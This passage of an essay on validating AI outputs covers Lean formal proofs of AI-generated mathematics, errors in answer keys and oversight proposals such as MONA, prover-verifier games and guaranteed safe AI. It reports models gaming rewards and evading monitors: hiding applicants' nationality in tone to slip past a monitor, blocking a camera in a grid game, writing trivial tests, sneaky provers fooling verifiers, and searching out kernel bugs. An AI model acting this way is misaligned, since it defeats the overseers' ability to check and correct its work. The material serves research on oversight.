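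A user can leave a gap in a proof by typing the word "sorry", which Lean accepts provisionally, or add axioms, statements that Lean takes as true without proof. Both are easy to find because Lean can list them. A complete proof has no gaps and usually depends only on the three standard axioms of classical mathematics. Most proofs also draw on mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that hundreds of people have written and reviewed.

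Lean's kernel does not check whether a formal statement means what a person intended. Bertrand's postulate, which Pafnuty Chebyshev proved in the 1850s, is that for every whole number n from 1 upwards, there is a prime greater than n and no greater than 2n. If somebody formalises this as a claim about every natural number in Lean, the formal statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and no prime is both greater than 0 and no greater than 0. An AI system could disprove it in a line or two, and the kernel would be right to accept the disproof. A mistake in formalisation can also make a statement trivially true. If a statement applies only to numbers greater than 5 and less than 3, Lean will accept a proof of anything about them, because there are no such numbers.

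Such slips are common in machine-written statements. For *MathlibLemma* (2026), experts tried to prove a sample of machine-written statements that AI provers had failed on. They could not prove 22% of the sample, usually because a condition was missing, such as a requirement that a set be nonempty.

People have to read the formal statement of a theorem, and sometimes many of the definitions it relies on. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language models wrote all the Lean code for a theorem in quantum complexity theory. The research team and a co-author of the original paper then read the main formal statement and every definition it relied on, down to Lean's most basic ones, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended conditions. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026),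 AI agents found the proofs and formalised them, and the human author checked the main Lean definitions and statements.

A second program cannot entirely take over the job of checking that a formal statement matches an informal question. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains why. To compare the two mechanically, somebody must first translate the question into formal terms, and then the same doubt arises about that translation. However many translations follow, the process ends only when a person judges that one of them means the same as the original question.

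How much a person has to check depends on the statement being proved. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) relays the news that Claude took eleven days and about fourteen million lines of Lean to complete a project, begun by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard in 2024, to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody is going to read all of that, but the theorem itself, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, fits on one line and uses only school arithmetic. A person with Lean can therefore judge such an output correctly in a short time without reading the proof.

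### From First Proof to the ten certificates

At the start of the year, AI proofs still relied on expert readers. In February, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have their models answer ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought its proof for the second problem, written in ordinary mathematical prose, was probably right, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

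OpenAI's staff had also suggested strategies to the model and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts. The challenge's second round was more controlled. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received the same prompt for all ten problems.

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten results on long-standing problems. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, for the equivalent of roughly $2,000 at its public prices. People then prepared manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised each argument in Lean. The results included a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebra built from them. According to Quartz, the manuscript ran to 249 pages and the Lean files contained no "sorry",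 the placeholder Lean uses for a missing proof.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, collected 18 assessments of individual chapters, of varying depth, and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result. One of the two reviewers of chapter 8, on the largest possible volume of certain convex bodies, gave no counterexample but asked for major revision because some passages were too compressed to verify independently. The Sienickis also organised the project and wrote some of the assessments, so their survey is not an outside check.

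Later work supports several results more directly. One researcher proved a stronger version of the theorem in the chapter on lattices, the regular grids of points that some modern encryption relies on. If the definitions match, the stronger theorem implies OpenAI's. Another researcher constructed a separate counterexample to Connes's conjecture, so the disproof no longer depends on OpenAI's argument alone. That researcher worked outside the project but disclosed help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, so the confirmation still involved AI.

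A Lean certificate doesn't show who deserves credit for the ideas in a proof. Scientific American reported that the key step in one of the August results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI seemed to overlook in its first announcement.

### The reversed condition that was not there

One assessment reported an error in chapter 6, on quantum parallel repetition. In the games studied there, two players who cannot talk to each other, but may share entangled quantum particles, answer a referee's questions. If they cannot win one game with certainty, their chance of winning n copies at once should shrink exponentially as n grows. The day after the announcement, Yuen (2026) wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he had spent a couple of years on this topic in graduate school and counted the work among his proudest.

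The disputed passage involves a set D of games that the players have already won. Write W_i for winning game i and W_D for winning every game in D. The condition is

average over the games outside D of P(not W_i | W_D) > δ

When it holds, at least one remaining game has a chance of loss above δ, so adding that game to D multiplies the chance of winning everything in D by less than 1 − δ. Repeating the step lowers the chance further.

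In their early audit, the Sienickis misread the condition as a statement about winning, because the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar that marked "not". The manuscript was correct. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the players, given their wins so far, win each remaining game with probability 0.95. The true condition is false, since 0.05 is less than 0.1, but the altered one is true, and it gives no reason for the chance of winning every game to shrink. The objection was plausible, and the altered formula even had a counterexample. The Sienickis withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page, and they say that any account still listing it as an error is out of date.

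The chapter's Lean certificate could not have settled this dispute. It shows that the formal version of the theorem is true, but a formal proof can take a different route from the written one, so the written lemma could still have been wrong. Someone had to read the written proof to check it. *Exponential parallel repetition for entangled games*, a manuscript on Anthropic's website, claims a similar theorem by another route, starting from a modified game that Yuen devised with two colleagues. If that proof is sound, it supports the theorem but does not show whether the disputed lemma is correct.

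### Navier–Stokes: a checked theorem and an unchecked paper

The gap between a formal proof and a written one became a public issue after OpenAI made its largest claim, which concerned the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that such a flow can break down. Its proof describes a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. A vortex in the fluid shrinks and spins faster until the speed grows without bound in a finite time, while the energy stays finite. This corresponds to statements C and D in the institute's official formulation, two of the four statements whose proof would settle the problem.

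A group of agents, with about 10,000 running at once, found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* described the Lean files as the most important part of the release, because anyone can run the check without taking the company's word. Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, pending further scrutiny.

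In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean files with the paper and found that they do not match. They begin with a toy example of how this can happen. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which is −1 at x = 0, and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The model returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only that the code ran might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

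The same thing can happen in any automatic translation whose only goal is an accepted proof. The system starts with a formal theorem and a written proof, drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, and revises the draft until Lean's kernel accepts it. The procedure doesn't reward staying close to the written argument, and if that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

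In the Navier–Stokes paper, Lemma 8.6 bounds the solution φ of an equation by the size of the function F that goes into it. Both are functions on a torus, a square with its opposite edges joined. Writing ‖·‖ₘ for the largest value reached by a function or any of its derivatives up to order m, the two versions are

paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The solution is a sum of waves, one for each frequency k in a two-dimensional grid, and the sum must converge. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, while each derivative of F that the proof can bound shrinks it by the same factor. With four extra derivatives, the waves shrink like 1/|k|³, which is fast enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses 1/|k|⁴, which takes a fifth extra derivative. Because it needs that additional derivative, Lean's bound is weaker than the paper's, so the kernel has checked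 a weaker statement than the lemma.

The second mismatch concerns a term that involves the fluid's pressure. The paper bounds it using a quantity B, which measures the size of the difference between two velocity fields within a region. The Lean bound also includes a quantity A, which measures how sharply that difference varies, and its proof uses a different argument. The paper relates A to B, but Bastounis and colleagues say this relation cannot turn the Lean bound into the paper's.

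They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that Lean has established the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The practical danger is to mathematicians who learn from the paper, because anyone who uses the four-derivative bound elsewhere is relying on a step that Lean's kernel never checked.

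Bastounis and colleagues also argue that a faithful translation must remove the ambiguities of mathematical prose, and that doing so is harder in general than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. This rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but people can still compare one lemma with one piece of code. When asked about each of the two passages, GPT-6 Astra described the mismatch in a little over three minutes. The researchers still had to check its answers by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming. This fits the results on AI critics, which help most when a person can confirm the fault they point to.

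### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems or groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard problems.

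*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that 162 of the manuscripts, or 22%, came with Lean proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites an OpenAI representative's statement that about half of the results went out without full verification. The two figures may measure different things, since one result can have several manuscripts and some results may have been checked in other ways. On either count, hundreds of manuscripts still needed a person to check them, and OpenAI warned that the unformalised ones could contain errors.

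Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three. According to Fakti, it also revised 14 more, correcting proofs and clarifying assumptions, and said that an internal audit had found the problems. OpenAI promised to keep earlier versions public alongside any corrections. The 17 affected manuscripts are about 2.4% of the release, but this is not the error rate, because it counts only faults found by then. A formal proof would expose a sign error that breaks an argument, because the next step would no longer follow.

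The number of readers is the harder limit here. If a specialist needed two weeks per manuscript, an optimistic figure for a new proof of an old conjecture, 560 unformalised manuscripts would take more than twenty years of full-time work. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to release the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said the panel had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times Australia reported that the panel had not endorsed them. Advising on a release is a much smaller task than checking 722 proofs.

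Lean also can't verify how a proof was found, so a reader can accept a theorem and still doubt the account of its discovery. Engadget quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who advises treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until people can use the model and repeat the result.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and released the model's output for two of them, so experts could begin reading those two. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little space a thin needle can sweep out as it turns to point in all directions. The other is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm for a certain problem must be.

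The third claim concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Another of the Clay institute's prize problems is to construct the theory rigorously and prove that its particles have a minimum mass above zero. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted "to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. When Hindustan Times published its account in early November, outsiders could not examine the argument or even the exact statement it is meant to prove. Publishing a precise statement would at least have let outsiders judge whether it answers the prize question.

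### Mistakes in the answer key

People's answers to mathematical questions, which serve as gold labels for AI systems, can be wrong too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems for testing models. In June 2026, it published corrections for errors in 42% of the problems. An error could be in a problem's wording or in its stored answer, so fewer than 42% of the answers may have been wrong. The error rate was high even though mathematicians wrote the problems, in a subject where answers are unusually definite.

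Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 100 problems, a model is equally likely to solve a problem whether or not the key is right, and a wrong model answer never matches a wrong key. A weak model that solves 20% of the problems disagrees with the key on 82 and is right on only 2 of these, so testers can safely attribute disagreements to the model's mistakes. A strong model that solves 95% disagrees on 14.5 problems, on average, and is right on 9.5 of these, so about two thirds of the disagreements come from mistakes in the key.

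A test's owner who still trusted the answer key would mark the strong model down for correct answers. Training a policy against such a key would be worse, because it would reward the policy for reproducing the key's errors, as in the vault puzzle. Someone has to settle each disagreement between the model and the key by other means, such as an independent calculation for a numerical answer or a formal proof for a theorem.

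### Whether a computer's check is enough

On an optimistic reading of 2026, formal proof validates outputs far beyond human reach. Wang's model judges accepted many fluent wrong answers, but fluency does not affect whether a sound kernel accepts a proof. The kernel also applies the same rules however capable the system that wrote the proof, so a widening capability gap does not by itself make its verdict less reliable.

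DeMillo and Lipton reject this interpretation. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and that formal verification of programs could not replace this process. They now call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution" of mathematics and raise objections about definitions, software and usefulness.

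They illustrate the trouble with definitions using Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. Euler had simple solids such as cubes in mind. But V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cubical hollow inside it, and mathematicians took about a century to define exactly which solids satisfy the formula. A model could make a similar mistake in defining the terms of an open conjecture and correctly prove the wrong statement.

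The example also supports Lean to some extent. An attempt to prove Euler's formula formally for every solid with flat faces would have failed, because the formula is false for the picture frame. A checker cannot choose which solids people meant. That choice takes thought, but people can make it once for each theorem instead of at every step of the proof.

DeMillo and Lipton object that the kernel is a program, and programs have bugs. Citing Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, they report that AI agents exposed flaws in Lean in the summer of 2026. Lean's kernel accepted invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. An independent checker, Nanoda, missed the errors too. Ensembles of reward models failed in the same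 way, because their members shared the same blind spots.

A single flaw in the kernel can do great damage, because in ordinary logic a proof of one contradiction can be used to prove any statement. The flaw also becomes an error in the reward when an AI system is trained on the kernel's verdicts. A proof that exploits the bug earns full reward, so a long enough search may find one. But people can fix a bug in a small program and then recheck every stored proof, while a human grader who accepts persuasive mistakes is harder to correct. The bugs are a good reason to use several checkers with different designs and to treat surprising results with suspicion, but the kernel still checks proofs far more reliably than a tired referee.

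Their strongest objection is that an unreadable proof is of little use even if it is correct. They write that a formal certificate conveys a single bit of information, whereas readers can learn methods from a good proof and apply them elsewhere. They suggest that a laboratory pick one result and send a representative to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it and answer the audience's questions.

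Other mathematicians share much of this concern without dismissing Lean. According to DeMillo and Lipton, Tao argues that mathematicians have valued solving problems too much relative to explaining and absorbing the solutions, and that machine proofs people have not absorbed discourage them from looking for more illuminating ones. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's worry that a rumour can now set off a massive AI effort to solve a problem before the original researchers have finished, which gives people a reason to keep promising ideas secret. Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that the AI laboratories were doing only one part of the job. Benjamin Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he does not know that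 a theorem is true until he has worked through it himself.

A single bit, right or wrong, is most of what someone needs to judge a system's outputs, and a gold label usually carries no more than that. DeMillo and Lipton's complaint about usefulness concerns what mathematics is for, and one can accept it entirely and still trust the theorem. But it matters to validation in one respect, because people who don't understand the proofs will find it harder to notice a wrong definition. They usually notice one when a result conflicts with something they already understand. If checked proofs multiply while understanding falls behind, people will become less reliable at checking definitions, which Lean leaves to them.

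### Why mathematics is the easiest case

Mathematics suits this kind of check better than any other field, partly because definitions settle what its objects are. A prime number is whatever the definition says it is, so a formal statement can completely capture a question about primes. In an accident inquiry, by contrast, no definition guarantees that the description of the valves and people involved is accurate.

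Validation is also easier because people stated many of the famous problems long before any AI system attempted them, often briefly and carefully. The Clay institute published its formulation of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000, so OpenAI's system could not present an easier problem as the original. This protection is weaker for the partial results among the 722 manuscripts, where the model may have written the statement as well as the proof and a reader has to judge whether the statement is worth proving.

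Mathematicians also have a shared library of definitions, so they don't have to check everything from scratch. Where the library covers little, formally proving the results of even a modest paper takes a lot of work. Epoch AI gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. The written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. AI systems can now write code on that scale, so computers do most of this work.

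After mathematics, software is probably the field best suited to formal proof, since a program is itself a formal object, but the results there are noticeably worse. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested whether models could fix faults in real programs and prove the repairs correct, which required a formal specification of each repair. Of the specifications by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed an audit's four other tests, 36% did not faithfully express the request in the bug report. A bug report is often a few informal sentences from a user, and nobody has spent years agreeing on exactly what they mean. Formal guarantees for AI systems in general would require specifications of aims much vaguer than a bug report's.

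## Proposals to confine AI to work people can check

Formal proof suits mathematics better than most other work, and nobody has yet shown that AI helpers or training on easier cases can validate the rest. One response is to use or train advanced AI only on work where a person, with tools if necessary, can tell good output from bad. People would give up some of what AI could do so that they could validate the work it does.

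### Where the limit would apply

A rule that confines AI to work people can check is vague unless it specifies who checks the work, how long they have, which tools they may use and how many mistakes they may make. For example, a department that uses AI to summarise reports might allow a kind of work only if a trained analyst, given one hour, the full report and a search tool, accepts at most 2% of the wrong outputs. The department would have to measure that rate on outputs from the current version of the model, because training can raise it, as it did for Wang's model judges.

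The limit could apply to the tasks people give AI, the rewards they use to train it, or the form its outputs must take.

| Limit on | What the department would do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Have the policy list the costs and dates in a report, but not judge whether the inquiry reached the right conclusion | The policy may have learned bad habits while training on other work |
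| Training rewards | Reward only those outputs or steps that a person has judged | Somebody may later give the policy work that nobody can judge |
| Form of outputs | Accept a summary only if every claim cites a page | A summary may cite every page correctly and leave out the main finding |

Limits on tasks and actions are already familiar. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give the examples of agents that play games and agents that manage a data centre's workload within safe settings. They think such limits are sensible but too narrow for general-purpose agents, which can usually reach the same outcome in many ways. For instance, a rule against deleting a file does little if the agent can overwrite the file.

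### Whether checking is easier than producing

How much work these proposals would allow depends largely on whether checking an output takes less effort than producing it. In everyday life it often does. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and a buyer can tell that software is useful without being able to write it. Christiano, who helped devise the vault puzzle, thinks these examples bear directly on whether people can delegate work to AI, but John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks they are misleading.

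In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth traces part of the optimism to computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most experts believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. For example, testing a password guess takes an instant, but finding the right password may take centuries. But every problem in NP is easy to check by definition, so the conjecture compares checking with solving only for problems that are easy to check.

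His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can check, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Christiano replied with the example of a pile of sand. If someone asks for a pile more than six inches tall, it is easy to make one twelve inches tall, but deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments and some thought about what "tall" means. The customer can avoid that decision by asking for a taller pile. Similarly, a customer who asked for a program that halts could reject one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops only if it finds one.

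A producer can also hand over evidence with the work. One participant in the discussion gave the example of numbers that are the product of two primes. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to confirm that a very large number has exactly two prime factors. If the producer supplies the two primes, a computer can check them almost at once.

Wentworth answers that sending work back fails against an adversary, who will look for outputs that wrongly seem clear to the checker. He also considers everyday experience a biased sample, because people mostly hand over work they can check and tolerate mistakes. He writes that hardly anyone would feel competent to review papers if missing an error carried a death sentence. The reply was that nobody would write papers on those terms either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching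 fraud.

Some arithmetic shows when sending work back is enough. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being right and clear enough to accept, and a probability q of being wrong but looking right. The checker rejects everything else and asks again. However many attempts that takes, the share of accepted work that is wrong is

q / (p + q)

If 20% of a policy's attempts are right and clear (p) and 1% are misleading (q), about one accepted piece in 21 is wrong. If p falls to 1% on a harder task and q stays the same, half of the accepted work is wrong. Training against the checker's verdicts can increase this share by raising q.

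The rule therefore relies on people knowing when they cannot judge, which they can do to some extent. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they knew the solution were far better judges than the rest. Keeping only their verdicts would have made the checks much more reliable, though a fifth of those verdicts were still wrong.

Like supporters of AI critics, defenders of delegation rely on flaws being easy to confirm once someone points them out. One defender had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown the attack. Another participant objected that fixing reported flaws one by one never proves that none remain.

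In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth wrote that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would probably find faults he had not noticed that made his life worse. Buyers can't avoid faults they don't know to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research by AI systems to have hidden faults for the same reason. Even a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator was the best for him would not help, he says, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to check the proof's assumptions about them.

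Commenters replied that anyone can find faults in an object with enough effort, so what matters is how much effort it takes. A refrigerator with hidden faults still keeps food cold, and people benefit greatly from relying on things they could not have made. One commenter found that research into popular products mostly turned up clever features he had missed. Another suggested giving AI systems the tasks that are easiest to check and acting on the results only when the expected gain is positive.

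The halting example is a weak objection to the proposal, since the customer chooses which programs to accept. Hidden faults are a stronger objection. Wentworth's refrigerator passes every check its buyer makes, so the buyer has no reason to return it. Rejecting unclear work means losing some good outputs, and it protects people only from outputs they know they cannot judge, not from those they wrongly think they can. How much that matters depends on the damage a hidden fault can do. A refrigerator that wastes electricity is a nuisance, but a single fault in the design of a reactor's shutdown system could cause a disaster.

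### Rewarding steps whose purpose people can see

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) as a limit on training rewards. They intended it for agents that take several steps, because an early step can corrupt the evaluation of a later one.

Suppose the department's policy first takes notes on a report and then writes a summary, which a program compares with the notes. The policy could leave every complication out of the notes so that a simple summary passes. Say that an editor gives honest notes 0.7, and the summary based on them earns 0.6. The editor gives thin notes only 0.5, but the summary based on them earns 0.95. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts the later reward towards the earlier step:

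honest notes: 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3
thin notes: 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45

The policy therefore learns to take thin notes. Under MONA, the only reward for the note-taking step is the editor's score, 0.7 for honest notes or 0.5 for thin ones, so the policy learns to take honest notes. The editor only has to prefer fuller notes and doesn't need to detect the trick.

Under MONA, the reward for a step is generally its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step led to. An agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts understand to the area under a spotlight. Researchers in scalable oversight try to widen this area, whereas MONA keeps the agent inside it.

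The researchers tested the method on three small problems where they knew what good behaviour was. In a programming problem, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests and then a program that had to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same right output. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. Under MONA, it earned a lower reward but wrote better programs. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

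In a second problem, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one after seeing only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always matched the right decision, while cash flow matched it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality.

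The model trained without MONA had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, its text praised a very low ratio of debt to income. For an English applicant with identical finances, its text emphasized how little money was left over. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, this model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change did not affect its score.

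The remaining problem was a simple game on a grid. An agent earned one point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both, which raised its total if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, but the MONA agent did not. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction in which agents might learn to collude, but the agents trained in the ordinary way never settled on collusion, so the comparison was inconclusive.

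Approval has to stay independent of outcomes. When the researchers based approval on a frozen copy of the model's decision after it read the rewritten application, the model again learned to signal nationality through tone, this time to influence the frozen copy. Better forecasters could cause a similar problem, because traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that the model would earn it by cheating.

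MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. A model can still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers, or tell a user what they want to hear. The overseer judging each step will sometimes approve bad work, as the graders in the earlier experiments did. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and for a highly capable system those steps may be very small. MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning would add for longer tricks, so a model may still carry them out for other reasons.

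The reward that MONA gave up in these experiments came from cheating, so nobody lost anything of value. In other settings, MONA could give up something valuable. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, it played a move that top players at first thought was a mistake. An overseer who rewarded only moves that looked promising would probably have trained AlphaGo not to play it.

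An agent trained with MONA can still surpass its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval of each step equals that step's long-run value, assuming an expert takes over afterwards, the agent does at least as well as that expert. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose tricks they thought people could usually detect and correct.

### Training answers to be easier to check

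A developer can also train a model to write answers that weaker judges can follow. For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this using school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the *verifier*, learned to score solutions by how likely they were to be correct. A much larger model, the *prover*, wrote the solutions. It earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly when playing a "helpful" role, and for incorrect ones that the verifier scored highly when playing a "sneaky" role.

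Before each new round of training, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions from earlier provers, including the sneaky ones, so later verifiers were trained on more kinds of misleading solutions. They wanted a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (*completeness*) and rejects wrong solutions from any prover of the same kind (*soundness*). They could only approximate these goals and test soundness against a limited number of attacks. Sneaky provers generally took longer to fool the later verifiers.

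People then judged the solutions, with 45 seconds for each. They judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately after training as before, although it now solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than a prover that the researchers had trained only to get the right answer, a shortfall they call the *legibility tax*. But training only for the right answer can make solutions harder to check. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

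The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, though they had not tuned the training for every size. It isn't clear where a person would fall on this scale.

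Legible solutions are not always easy to check. As training went on, the sneaky prover's mistakes became more subtle and people became worse at spotting them, though the researchers say the pilot study behind this finding had design flaws. A familiar, tidy layout helps people confirm a right answer but can also hide the mistakes in a wrong one. The method also needs an answer key during training. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on subjects with a key would carry over to subjects without one, as in the experiments on easy and hard questions, but they tested only one subject. Some judgements, such as recognising a face, have no explanation to make legible, because few people could say how they make them.

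Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They first train a *solver* only to be right, then leave it fixed and train a *translator* to put its solutions into a checkable form. Because the training for legibility never changes the solver, it should not make the solver less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested the same division, partly because they worried that training a model's working to look good could teach it to conceal its intentions.

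The drawback is that the translation may not match the solver's own reasoning, as Bastounis and colleagues found with the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof. People who only want to know whether the answer is right can ignore the mismatch, as long as the translated argument is sound. It matters more to those who want to learn how the solver reached its answer, or whether it will reason the same way next time.

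### Proofs about a model of the world

David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more demanding limit in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They note that critical infrastructure must already meet high safety standards, and expect that some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical. They argue that above certain levels of risk or capability, developers should have to present evidence justifying high confidence that a system is safe.

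Their design has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier*, which here need not be a language model, produces a certificate that the system meets the specification under the world model. Ideally the certificate is a formal proof, which a program can check as Lean checks the proof of a theorem.

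Suppose an AI system writes a control program for a reservoir gate. According to the world model, rivers and rain raise the water by at most 5 centimetres an hour, and a fully open gate lowers it by 8. The specification requires the water to stay below 300 centimetres. The program reads the level every hour and opens the gate fully whenever the level is 290 or higher.

If a reading is below 290, the level an hour later is below 295. If a reading is between 290 and 295, the gate opens and the level falls by at least 3.

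Water that starts below 290 therefore never reaches 295, so the program meets its specification. Anyone who wants to rely on the program has to judge two flow rates and one limit, but doesn't need to understand how it works. Checking would be no harder if a far more capable system had written a far more complicated program.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. A storm that raises the water by 20 centimetres an hour, or a branch that jams the gate, would cause a flood even if every step of the proof were correct. A world model can include the probability of a storm, but someone has to estimate it. Engineers have long records of rainfall and know how gates fail, but nobody has a comparable description of how a misleading summary would affect a minister's decisions. An assistant that can take on any job would need a model of nearly everything its actions might affect.

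Specifications are also hard to get right. Wentworth gives the example of a contractor who delivers a large piece of code. He says that formally stating what he wanted from the code would take him at least as much work as writing it, and that he would expect a security expert to distrust the assumptions behind a proof that it was secure. The *SWE-Proof* results on misstated bug reports support his view. AI systems could write the world model and the specification, but people would then have to check both, and a mistake in either would undermine every certificate based on it.

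Dalrymple and colleagues think research could plausibly deliver such guarantees while keeping AI systems competitive with those that lack them. This seems most plausible for controllers of gates, aircraft or power grids, where engineers already work with mathematical models. For a system that gives advice or does research, people would still face a hard judgement, but it would mostly be about the model of the output's effects instead of the output itself.

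### What the limits cost

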